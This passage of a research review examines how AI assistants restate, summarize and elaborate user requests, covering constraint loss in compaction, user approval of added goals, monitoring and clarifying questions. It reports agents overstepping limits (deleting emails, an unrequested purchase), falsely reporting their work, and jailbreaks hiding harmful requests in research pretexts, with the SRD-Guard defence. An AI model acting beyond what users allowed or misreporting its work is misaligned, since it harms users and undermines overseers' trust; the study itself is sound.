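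They use "constraint" more broadly than Wang and colleagues, to include the features a user wanted. These survived much better than other instructions.

| What the user specified | Dropped from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The counts are fairly small (for example, 14 of 39 instructions about how to work). A second judge, from a different company, found a higher overall loss of 24.5% but the same contrast.

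Even in the two categories with the lowest rates, about 64% of the instructions remained in the summaries, far more than the 17% Wang and colleagues found. Different models wrote the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. The constraints also differed. People in real sessions stated theirs because they mattered to the work, while a planted rule about metric units may have been unrelated to the rest of the record.

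Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It needs to know what to build, but it can continue, wrongly, without knowing what to leave alone. Repetition may also matter. An agent building a search box will mention it in dozens of messages, while "don't touch the login page" may appear only once. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a constraint made it more likely to be kept, up to about 30 repetitions.

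A separate test tracked whether rules survived many rounds of compaction. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth was missing 1.93 and the thirtieth was missing 2.65. The summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

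These losses accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. But the averages probably overstate how fast this happens. Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it also went through compaction less often. The later averages therefore mostly reflect the two models that left out more rules per summary.

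It is less clear whether losing a rule makes an agent more likely to break it. In the program-building test, agents broke 0.6% of dropped rules before the next compaction and 0.3% of kept ones. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. The inbox experiment showed a much larger effect, perhaps because the lost instruction forbade the most obvious next step, whereas an agent that loses a rule against using the internet may never need the internet.

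### Wishes the user has withdrawn

A summary can also keep a request that the user has since changed. Suppose a user asks for a program in Java and later changes this to Python. The summary "the user wants a Java program" repeats the original request but omits the change, so it attributes to the user a wish they no longer have.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that tests how models handle requests that change during a conversation. The researchers turned each of 125 tasks with checkable answers, including programming, maths and database queries, into a conversation in which a simulated user replaces some details and withdraws others, but always ends up wanting the original task.

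Eight models fully completed 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, but only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. In conversations of equal length, the average score was 0.734 out of 1 when the user stated everything at the start and then only confirmed it, and 0.469 when the user changed their mind.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did leave out something the user had withdrawn, so the lower scores don't prove that withdrawn requests remained in the answers. In function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. The benchmark also scores answers, not restatements.

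It does show whether summaries help. The following scores are for one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on conversations with a medium number of changes.

| What the model worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Two-phase compaction | 0.392 |
| The conversation and a model's list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a correct list of current requirements | 0.549 |
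| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

Neither kind of summary helped much. Zhang and colleagues point out that a summary can keep both the old and new values, so the model still has to work out which applies.

The paper's tool, StateForge, keeps a list of current requirements and updates it after every message. When the user withdraws a requirement, StateForge removes it and any conclusions that depended on it. This recovered only part of the loss. Even when the list was correct, the score was well below that for a single message, perhaps because the old conversation was still present and misled the model. Simple recaps with the same number of model calls did about as well as StateForge, so the benefit may come from restating the requirements rather than from the form of the list.

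### Storing constraints apart from the summary

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping a separate list of only the side constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply if the user brought up something unrelated several turns later. It records each such instruction in one sentence, with a short excerpt from the message as evidence. After compaction, the system adds this list to the end of the summary.

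The list captured 90% to 95% of the planted constraints, depending on the setting. Wang and colleagues then gave a model two possible responses to a new request, only one of which obeyed the constraint. With the summary alone, the model chose the right response about 54% of the time, little better than the 46% to 51% when it had not seen the constraint at all. With the list, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time.

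Just telling the summarizing model to preserve constraints helped less. In the chat records, this instruction raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

The list can itself add an interpretation the user didn't intend. Someone who writes "keep it short" about one email may not want every later answer to be short, but if the list records the remark as a lasting rule, that rule will survive every compaction. The prompt tells the small model to discard doubtful cases. However, the published results count only the planted constraints the list caught, not the passing remarks it turned into rules. Keeping the user's words beside each entry at least lets someone check the entry against them.

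### Do additions and omissions follow one pattern?

In these records, briefs gain details that help a model find something or carry out a task, and summaries lose limits on how to do the task. Both changes can make a request more like a typical one. For example, a rewrite might treat "The Night We Met" as a song, or a request to sort through spam as a request to delete it, because that is what people usually mean.

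Omitting part of a request can also expand what it permits. If "Delete the old drafts in the test folder" becomes "Delete the old drafts," the request now covers drafts in every folder. Dropping "don't act until I tell you to" likewise lets the agent act before the user tells it to. Omitting a requested feature loses part of the request but doesn't permit anything new.

Length could explain much of the contrast between briefs and summaries. A brief expands a title into a full instruction, while the summaries in Wang and colleagues' main tests were on average 182 times shorter than the records they replaced, so they had to omit nearly everything. But length can't explain why summaries lose instructions about how to work more often than descriptions of what to build. The purpose of the summaries might, since the models are prompted to include whatever the next model needs to continue. The small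 model that kept over 90% of constraints was used only to record them.

None of these studies compares additions with omissions in the same texts, as a test of the asymmetry hypothesis would. The judge in *Lost in Delegation* looked for details that a brief had added or changed. Wang et al. and Salle et al. searched summaries for constraints that users had stated, so they would not have noticed invented ones. Salle et al. found that summaries contradicted only 3 of the 269 constraints, so reversals seem rare.

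A fair comparison with people could test whether models pull requests towards the typical case, if it included both typical and unusual requests. If they do, they should make more wrong additions to the unusual requests than people do, and what they leave out should more often be the unusual part.

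## What users think of added interpretation and whether they notice it

The person who made a request can often judge an addition better than an annotator can. If that person likes what a model added, objecting that they never said it may seem pedantic. In several studies, people liked such additions, at least when researchers asked.

### Requests that people preferred to their own wording

In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new program for writing code. Each requirement had the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". GPT-4o then revised the requirements using details about each writer, such as age, education and work experience. In an invented example, a request for "clearer error messages" might become a request for clearer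 messages that also suggest a correction.

The writers compared each revision with their original. In 43% of the 130 cases, they said the revision brought out something they had not stated but considered important. In 35%, they said it helped them understand their own requirement. They reported a factual or logical error in seven revisions (5%). They also rated the revisions as clearer, better reasoned and closer to what they had meant. No participant's median rating favoured the original on any of these qualities.

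This is stronger evidence for additions than the plausibility ratings in Sarkar and colleagues' study of rewritten prompts, because the judges here had made the requests themselves. It also fits Grice's account of why people leave things unsaid.

In Hymel and Johnson's *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), fifty people described software they wanted someone to build. GPT-4 and a freelance expert each turned the description into a list of features, and neither could ask the person any questions. Participants rated how well each list matched their idea, without being told which list was GPT-4's. GPT-4's lists averaged 8.45 out of 10 and the experts' lists 7.35. GPT-4's average response was about three times as long as the description and the instructions together, which means much of what participants approved must have been elaboration.

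Some aspects of the comparison favoured GPT-4. The experts had only an hour and had to write at least 20 features, while GPT-4 was told to write at least 40. GPT-4's lists were about five features longer on average. Its list was always "Document 01", so the order could have affected the ratings. The experts' scores varied much more than GPT-4's, which suggests that some weak freelancers pulled the experts' average down. Hymel and Johnson's employer, Crowdbotics, sponsored the study.

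People also seem to like answers that respond to what a message implies. In Hota and Jokinen's experiments, the messages included indirect requests for help, such as a complaint that a laptop keeps crashing. Models answered each message with and without a short description of the kind of intent it implied. In a follow-up, 29 people compared ten pairs of answers and picked the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen had selected pairs whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, so the preference would probably be weaker for typical pairs. The prompt also told the models what kind of intent to look for, so the result doesn't show that people like answers based on a model's own guess.

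### What approval can show

A writer may approve an addition because they meant it all along, because the revision persuaded them, or because they did not look closely. Mircea and colleagues' results are compatible with all three explanations.

Many of the writers plausibly meant what GPT-4o added. They all used programs of this kind, and many of their needs were probably common enough for a model to guess. Mircea and colleagues expect models to guess less well for new kinds of software. Five short requirements also leave out a lot, so a model that guessed well could add many details.

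However, the writers said what they considered important only after reading the revision, so some may have sincerely agreed with an idea that was new to them. The 35% of cases where a revision improved the writer's understanding are similarly ambiguous, because a text that helps people understand what they need may also change what they want. This can be a benefit, and good human analysts do it too, but the revised requirement can be better than the first version without being what the writer originally meant.

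GPT-4o improved the wording and added content at the same time, and writers who liked the clearer wording may have been more generous in judging whether the revision matched their intent. When Mircea and colleagues analysed the 130 comparisons individually, closeness to intent improved the least of the four qualities they measured, with an effect size of 0.76 compared with about 0.85 for the others. Participants also chose "worse" more often for closeness to intent than for the other qualities, so they distinguished good writing from faithful writing to some extent.

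The reported errors suggest that some writers did not look closely or did not know enough to see a problem. The ten experienced participants reported six errors in their 50 revisions (12%), while the other 16 reported one in 80. If GPT-4o made errors equally often for both groups, the less experienced writers would have had about ten errors in their revisions and missed about nine.

That calculation depends on few errors, and one or two critical participants could account for most of the six. Experienced users may also write more specialised requirements, which are harder to revise correctly. An independent expert could check this by looking for errors in both groups' revisions. *Advancing Requirements Engineering through Generative AI* (2023) gives another reason to suspect overconfidence. Two people were remarkably confident in requirements they had drawn up with a model, although the paper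 also reports that models propose many irrelevant or partly inaccurate requirements.

The questionnaire also had no category for an addition that was accurate but unwanted. If GPT-4o added voice control to a requirement and the writer had no interest in it, the writer would answer "no" to both the question about important additions and the one about factual or logical errors. The 5% therefore measures only errors, and the rate of unwanted additions could be higher. In written comments, participants mentioned a loss of meaning or focus nine times and overly elaborate phrasing three times, though most said they had no complaints.

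Even this study probably made additions easier to notice than they usually are, because the writers could see both versions and answered a question about whether the revision had added anything. When an assistant writes a brief for a second model, the user may not see the brief or be asked about it.

### How to separate the explanations

A researcher could test whether approval reflects what people already wanted by randomly showing them opposite additions. For example, if writers ask for clearer error messages, half would see a revision that also asks for the messages to be as brief as possible, and half would see one that also asks for as much detail as possible.

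Suppose 80% of each group approved the addition they saw. Because the groups were random, about 80% of all the writers would have approved "brief" and about 80% would have approved "detailed". These shares must overlap by at least 60% of the writers:

80% + 80% − 100% = 60%

At least 60% would therefore have approved either addition. Nobody can have meant both, so their approval would be almost no evidence of what they originally wanted. If instead 70% approved "brief" and 20% approved "detailed", the two groups might not overlap at all, and approval would be much more informative.

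The next step would be to separate persuasion from inattention. A day later, the researcher could ask the writers, without showing them the revision, whether they want brief or detailed messages. If the revisions persuaded them, those who saw "brief" should choose it more often than those who saw "detailed". If they approved without reading closely, the version they saw should make little difference to their choices. Including a few revisions that plainly contradict the original would measure attention directly, since careful readers should object to them.

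The researcher would also need writers who state their preferences without seeing a revision, to show what people want before a model suggests anything. Asking the same people before and after would be simpler, but the first question could give them ideas that affect their later answers.

Adding two more versions of each requirement would help to explain the ratings. One would correct only the wording, to show how much of the approval comes from better writing, and the other would be written by a human analyst with the same information as the model. A new study should also hide who wrote each version, because the participants in Mircea and colleagues' study knew they were judging AI output, which may have made some more trusting and others more critical. Hymel and Johnson's participants gave higher scores to lists they believed a person had written (8.52) than to lists they attributed to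 AI (7.38). They may have favoured human work or assumed that a good list must have a human author.

### Expansions that people rejected

People who have trouble putting a thought into words may benefit most from a model that completes it, but may also find it hardest to correct a wrong completion. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), eight people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, tried four prototypes that turned spoken or typed fragments into pictures, sentences or summaries.

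One man described a trip with the words "I go to London for to eat, and it is awesome". The system took "for to eat" as "for Eid", the Muslim festival, and wrote a summary about a memorable experience of Eid celebrations in London. He called the result "not good at all". Mao and colleagues don't report whether the speech recognition or the language model introduced "Eid", but the summary also added celebrations he had never mentioned.

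Other failures began with correct input. A woman who wanted to ask a colleague about buying a theatre ticket entered the keywords "employee, date, theater". One suggested sentence made sense and used all three keywords, but it asked whether the employee was scheduled to work at the theatre that day. She said that such mismatches could make her more anxious when she was already nervous in public.

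The same participants often welcomed expansion. One man with severe aphasia gave a broken account of a statue of Mary, some candles and praying. The system turned it into a short paragraph about a "Spiritual Experience" that was a memorable part of his visit, and he was pleased that it had organised his thoughts. Another participant liked the questions a prototype suggested for her sister, saying, "Sometimes you can't come up with everything." She added that she would have asked them all herself, which could mean that the suggestions matched what she already meant to ask or that they gave her good ideas.

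Both the Eid summary and the statue summary contain the word "memorable", which doesn't appear in either man's quoted words. It is close in meaning to "awesome" or "nice", and neither man is reported to have objected to it. People can reject a false claim that they attended a religious festival much more easily than a slightly stronger adjective. Interviews about obvious mistakes may therefore miss the small embellishments that models also add to translations.

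Users may also agree with a restatement because they are tired of explaining themselves. One man told Mao and colleagues that after several failed attempts to make himself understood, he would give up or agree with people even if they had misunderstood him. He was describing conversations with people, but someone might accept a model's sentence for the same reason, whether or not they had noticed the mistake.

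### Which failures people notice

A survey of AI agent users gives some idea of which failures they expect to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) first used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents depart from users' expectations. One of these, "planning failure", includes leaving out an objective, reframing the goal and adding unnecessary complexity.

They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how easy to notice each one was, giving 365 sets of ratings. Users generally rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The serious failures that users expected to miss included agents acting without asking permission and agents falsely reporting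 what they had done.

This doesn't show that serious failures are inherently harder to see. People may judge a failure to be serious partly because they think they would miss it. The participants also read descriptions of what had gone wrong, so they rated how noticeable a failure seemed once they knew about it. A test of whether people notice failures would have to withhold those descriptions.

Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than those who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can also only report failures they have noticed. Someone who missed that their agent had changed the goal would answer that this had never happened to them, so the ratings from experience leave out the least noticeable cases.

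Users may also have trouble recalling these failures without a prompt. Before reading any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific failure of the kind Mittal and colleagues were studying. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. A survey that only asked users whether an assistant had ever attributed to them something they didn't say could therefore greatly underestimate how often they had seen it happen.

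Public reports have a similar gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 published incidents and found that 261 involved an agent going beyond what the user had asked. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another, a student asked an image program to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

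Both users could easily see what had happened, because people notice a charge on their card and know their own appearance. If the agent had only searched for "cheap organic eggs", the journalist might never have known that it had added a condition. The 261 cases show that people object to some additions, but published incidents can't show how many additions go unnoticed.

After a failure, one participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey began reviewing an agent's actual changes every time instead of trusting its summary. That works for code because a program can display every changed line. Users rarely get a similar comparison between their request and its restatement, and confirmation steps don't necessarily provide one.

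### How raters could teach models to elaborate

Approval of additions could also help explain why models make them. Developers often train models on human preferences. In a common version, raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer fuller restatements, training could teach the assistant to add interpretation even though nobody intended it.

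Mistakes that raters miss would strengthen the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds the same kind of goal to 100 restatements. The goal is right for 70 users and wrong for 30, but only 10 of those 30 notice. If everyone who sees no mistake prefers the fuller version, users will choose it in 90 of the 100 comparisons, and training would reward the addition as though it were right 90% of the time.

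Raters who judge other people's requests may be even less likely to notice added interpretation. A rater can see that staying on good terms with a landlord is a sensible goal, but can't know that this tenant is about to move out. Raters can therefore reward plausible inferences whether or not they are correct. The raters in Hota and Jokinen's experiments were in this position, because the researchers had written all 30 messages. Even the general kind of intent was often unclear. When 51 other people sorted the messages into three kinds of intent, the most popular answer for a typical message got about 72% of votes.

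Hota and Jokinen's results are the most direct evidence here that raters prefer answers that take account of implied meaning. In their main experiment, raters scored these answers about 0.25 to 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when users indirectly asked for guidance or expressed feelings. The advantage was smaller, and could be due to chance, when messages implied a question. These raters judged answers, though, and might not value the same qualities in a restatement.

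People who prefer explicit answers also do not necessarily prefer long ones. In one example from Hota and Jokinen, people preferred the more focused of two answers to the more diffuse one. Hymel and Johnson's participants gave GPT-4's longer lists higher scores but did not rate them significantly more complete, even though extra length should affect that rating most. They had only three levels of completeness to choose from, so a small difference would have been hard to detect. Several people with aphasia asked Mao and colleagues for shorter sentences, even though the prototype already limited sentences to ten words.

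A researcher could test the explanation by comparing the restatements a model writes before and after preference training, using the same requests and instructions. A separate group of raters could choose between restatements of equal length, only one of which adds a plausible goal. If raters preferred the restatements with added goals, and the model added more such goals after training, the explanation would have good support.

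The instructions, rather than training, may explain much of the elaboration in these studies. Mircea and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the requirements more complete and gave it an example of how to revise one. Hymel and Johnson set GPT-4 a minimum number of features because it had produced very few in early tests without one. Even with a minimum of 40, some of its lists had only 15. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human preferences, but that training did not make it elaborate at length every time it could.

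## Checking how an assistant has understood an instruction

A reviewer who has only an assistant's restatement of a request can't check whether it matches what the user asked for, so anything the assistant added becomes part of the standard for judging its work. A monitor (a program or second model that watches an agent for actions outside its task) has the same problem if it takes its description of the task from a brief or a summary.

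### One assumption from brief to final report

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant, "Can you shorten this email to my landlord? I don't want to sound angry." The draft gives the dates of four nights when noise in the stairwell kept the tenant awake. The tenant is about to move out and wants a calm written record in case the dispute goes to court. The assistant doesn't know this and assumes the tenant wants to stay on good terms with the landlord.

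| Stage | What the assistant writes or does |
|---|---|
| Brief | "Shorten the email and make it friendly, to keep the user on good terms with the landlord." |
| Plan | "Cut the list of dates, which reads like an accusation. End with thanks." |
| Action | Removes the four dates and adds a line of thanks |
| Final report | "I've shortened your email and made it friendlier, as you asked." |

Each step follows reasonably from the one before. A reviewer who starts from the brief would probably approve the plan, since a list of dates does make a complaint less friendly. They would probably also find the final report accurate.

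A reviewer who can see the tenant's own words could object to both the brief and the final report. The tenant didn't mention friendliness or good terms, so the brief adds a goal, and "as you asked" in the final report is wrong about the tone. The plan is harder to fault, because shortening an email means cutting something and the dates are an obvious choice. The brief is therefore the best place to look, and it comes before any work has been done.

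Comparing the texts would show that the assistant added a goal but not that the goal was wrong, because only the tenant knows about the court case. The comparison would also miss any assumption the assistant didn't write down. If the brief had repeated the request exactly and the assistant had still cut the dates to please the landlord, the reviewer would have to find the problem in the email itself.

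### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

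The new version also warns against taking this too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage on two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but its guess about what the user will conclude later is not "a decision the user has already made".

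The passage is about how a model should act, but it also fits restatements well. "The user wants a friendly email" presents a prediction about what the tenant would want as something the tenant has decided. Under this rule, the assistant could suggest a friendlier tone but should not tell a second model that the tenant had asked for one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, advises models to cover every reading of an ambiguous request where possible, and otherwise to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. An earlier version had a rule on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a guideline. Guidelines are the Spec's weakest rules, and a model may set one aside because of the context, even if the user hasn't told it to.

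OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a principle for agents, added in September 2025, under which the assistant should act like a consultant with a written scope of work and needs the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with an underspecified instruction should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling side effects.

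Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude. In *Claude new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. It concedes that rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and keeps strict rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. The loss of testability matters to a reviewer, who can fairly easily check whether an assistant listed its assumptions but will find it much harder to check whether it showed good judgment in leaving one out.

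These documents describe developers' aims. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for measuring that gap.

### Where the rules pull apart

An assistant that serves the user's underlying goal will sometimes do things the user didn't ask for. The consultant principle is supposed to limit this, but it relies on "implicit agreement", so the assistant has to work out what the user has agreed to, whereas a human consultant's client can read the scope of work before signing it. An assistant that believes the tenant wants good terms will also believe that the tenant has implicitly agreed to lose the dates, so the limit depends on the same inference that a reviewer would want to check.

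The rules on context create another conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use this information without overriding the details of the request or revealing private facts, and should work it in silently or naturally when it can.

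Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and the message must not reveal it. That is clearly right, but if the assistant also doesn't tell the user which memories it relied on, the user can't correct it.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. He also regrets a change to the list of risks. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) separated misaligned goals, which include misunderstanding the task, from errors in carrying it out, but the new list puts both under failures that originate with the model. The older distinction is useful here because comparing a restatement with the request can reveal a misunderstanding but not a badly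 executed step.

### Asking a clarifying question

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to messages between language models. Before sending a task to another model, a model can give it a test question to learn what kind of model it is and how it is likely to read the message. The value of the question is how much it reduces the expected loss, and the sender asks only when that value exceeds the burden of asking.

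The same calculation applies to asking a user a question. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the tenant wants good terms and a 20% chance that they want a record for court. The losses below are invented.

| Email the assistant writes | Loss if the tenant wants good terms | Loss if the tenant wants a record |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, without dates | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral, with dates | 2 | 0 |

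friendly: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

neutral: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should write the neutral email, which has an expected loss of 1.6. A truthful answer would reduce the loss to zero, so the question is worth 1.6, and the assistant should ask if the loss from interrupting the tenant is smaller than that. If the neutral email suited both kinds of tenant perfectly, the question would be worth nothing, even though the assistant would be just as unsure what the tenant wanted. This is a good argument for OpenAI's advice to cover every reading where possible.

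In experiments by Yang, Deen and colleagues, asking questions selectively improved the results even when the researchers counted each question against the score. They warn that models that ask by default could flood a large system with questions. But the experiments only had models question other models, and it is harder to put a value on a person's patience than on a model's computing time.

Current models don't seem to ask clarifying questions at the right times. In the experiments with incomplete instructions, some asked almost regardless of who was speaking, and others hardly asked at all.

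A model also has to detect that something is unclear before it can ask about it. When GPT-5 mistook a novel for a song, it may not have detected that the title could belong to anything else. Questions can also contain assumptions. "Should I ask for the repair by Friday or by Monday?" offers the tenant a choice of deadlines for a repair that nobody has mentioned.

### Confirming a restatement

Confirmation can catch assumptions the model didn't detect, because the user reads the whole restatement. The main difficulty is deciding how often to interrupt people. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

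In an initial study, eight people used existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. They checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the results were "so far off from what I originally intended" and thought an earlier stop might have allowed for clarification. Another said that anyone who had to check every step might as well do the task themselves. Some agents let users take control at any time, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look.

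Most participants handled errors by checking whether the result was right, going through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of this pattern and used it to place confirmation points where they should minimize the total expected time. They tested this with 48 people, who each used both the intermediate confirmations and a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate confirmations reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them.

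This is good evidence against leaving every check to the end. It is weaker evidence about restatements, because the participants were monitoring an agent's steps and repairing its mistakes. Spreading out the checks makes sense for wrong clicks, which can happen at any point, but a misreading of the request is there from the start, and finding it before the agent acts wastes the least work.

A rough calculation shows when an early confirmation saves time. Let p be the chance that the assistant has misread the request, c the chance that the user spots this in the restatement, and T the working time lost if they discover it only at the end. Confirming saves time on average if it takes less than

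p × c × T

With a 10% chance of a misreading, a 50% chance of spotting it and a 15-minute task, checking saves an expected 45 seconds. That is plenty of time to read two sentences, but perhaps not a page-long plan. People also skim long plans, which may make them less likely to spot a misreading. If the agent might delete or buy something, a misreading could do more harm than the lost time.

The value of c is the least certain part. People may approve an added goal because the restatement persuaded them or because they didn't read it closely, so a confirmation is weaker evidence of what they meant than an answer in their own words. A tenant in a hurry might have said yes to "You'd like to stay on good terms with your landlord, right?" but would probably have mentioned the court case if asked "What is the email for?"

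### Separating stated content from inferred content

An assistant can make a restatement easier to check by dividing it in two. The tenant's brief might look like this:

| From the user | Inferred by the assistant |
|---|---|
| Shorten the email | Keep it polite |
| Don't sound angry | The user wants to stay on good terms with the landlord |

A user could then focus on the second column, and a second model could treats its contents as guesses. If the tenant's draft contains dates that matter, labeling "good terms" as a guess gives the second model a reason to keep those dates.

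The weakness is that the assistant sorts its own content. An assistant that thinks "friendly" means the same as "not angry" will put it in the first column, where it looks more trustworthy than it would in an unmarked brief. Requiring the assistant to quote the request beside each stated item would help. A simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the user's message, but a reviewer has to judge whether "I don't want to sound angry" supports "friendly", which can be done at a glance.

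Marking assumptions also takes up space. Even the landlord request rests on dozens of them, and listing them all would make the one that matters hard to find. A sensible list would include only those that affect the result and that a user might plausibly reject, and choosing them again requires judgment. One way to shorten the list is to have the model rate each assumption for importance, as Sarkar and colleagues did.

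What a restatement should include also depends on who will read it. A brief for a model that writes to colleagues might include "somewhere with a different menu" but should leave out the pregnancy that explains it. The user should be able to see both the inference and the memory it came from.

### Keeping the user's exact words

The landlord request is 14 words long, so an assistant could easily copy it into the brief, the plan and the final report. A reviewer can then compare it with "make it friendly" and spot the difference, even if the assistant thought the two meant the same thing.

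Yang, Deen and colleagues include a version of this check in their system. A model writes four new versions of a message, and a separate call to the same model compares each with the original and the intended task. A version passes only if it keeps the same operation, target, scope, constraints, conditions and required output. The checker's input doesn't show which version the system would choose, and the original message always remains an option.

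Their results also suggest why systems shouldn't simply stop rewriting messages. They measured how often a receiving model failed to pick the intended task from a short set of options. Rewrites aimed at known weaknesses, such as not stating the expected output, produced 44% fewer errors than the original messages and 40% fewer than generic rewrites. These figures imply that generic rewrites produced only about 7% fewer errors than the originals.

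However, the checker knew the intended task because the researchers had defined it, and nobody has that information about a real user. The checker and the rewriter were also the same model, so they might share a misunderstanding. Picking a task from a list is easier than working one out while doing it, so the error rates may not carry over to real work, as Yang, Deen and colleagues themselves point out.

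Exact words have other limits. A second model can't act on "Shorten this" without the draft. In a long conversation the user may have changed their mind, so the system also needs the later messages and some way to tell which ones still apply. The original words can also contain private details that the second model doesn't need. And a model may have the exact words and still not follow them. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the user repeated "don't act" immediately after compaction.

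The second model needs a rule for cases where the brief conflicts with the user's words. Following the user's words seems the safer default, since the first model has no authority to approve its own inferences, even though it can explain them.

### Rewriting a request to expose its purpose

Some safety systems restate requests because the user's wording may be misleading. In a jailbreak, a user hides a harmful request inside a story, a role or a respectable-sounding reason so that a model will answer it. In *SRD-Guard*, Wang, Wan and Wang (2026) try to remove this framing. One of their examples is a request for bomb-making instructions that the user says are for scientific research only.

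SRD-Guard has a model write five more direct versions of each request. Four other models score the original and every version for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each text. It then decides as follows:

| Average scores | What SRD-Guard does |
|---|---|
| The original or any rewrite reaches 6 | Blocks the request |
| The original and all the rewrites are below 3 | Passes on the original |
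| In between, and the rewrites score higher on average than the original | Passes on the riskiest rewrite with a warning |
| In between, and the rewrites do not score higher | Passes on the original with a warning |

In the third case, the model that answers never receives the user's own words. Wang, Wan and Wang chose the riskiest rewrite because a model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request worded that way.

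The rewriting works well against disguised attacks. Across three kinds of jailbreak, SRD-Guard stopped an average of 91% of attacks on a model without safety training and all of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the rewriting step, those figures fell to 51% and 65%.

The rewriting model could find harmful purposes in innocent requests, even though its instructions forbid it to add any new objective, action, entity or intention. Wang, Wan and Wang acknowledge that no clear linguistic boundary separates a genuine reason from one used as a disguise. A chemist and an attacker may give the same reason in the same words, so removing that reason exposes the attacker's purpose but misrepresents the chemist's.

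They tested this with 300 harmless requests that look dangerous. With SRD-Guard, the two models wrongly refused 8% and 12% of them, only about seven and six more requests than without it (2.33 and 2 percentage points). Removing the rewriting step didn't lower these rates. With another defence, which has a model analyse the intention behind each request, the models refused 46% and 38%. At least on this test, SRD-Guard seldom blocked people because of a purpose they didn't have.

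Refusals are only one possible harm. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a burglar boasts about picking a lock, and the system passes on "Explain how to pick a lock" with a warning. If the model answers, the test records a success because the model didn't refuse, but the novelist gets instructions instead of a scene. To find such cases, someone would have to compare the rewrites of harmless requests with the originals. Giving the model both texts might avoid the problem, but any disguise in the original could then mislead it again.

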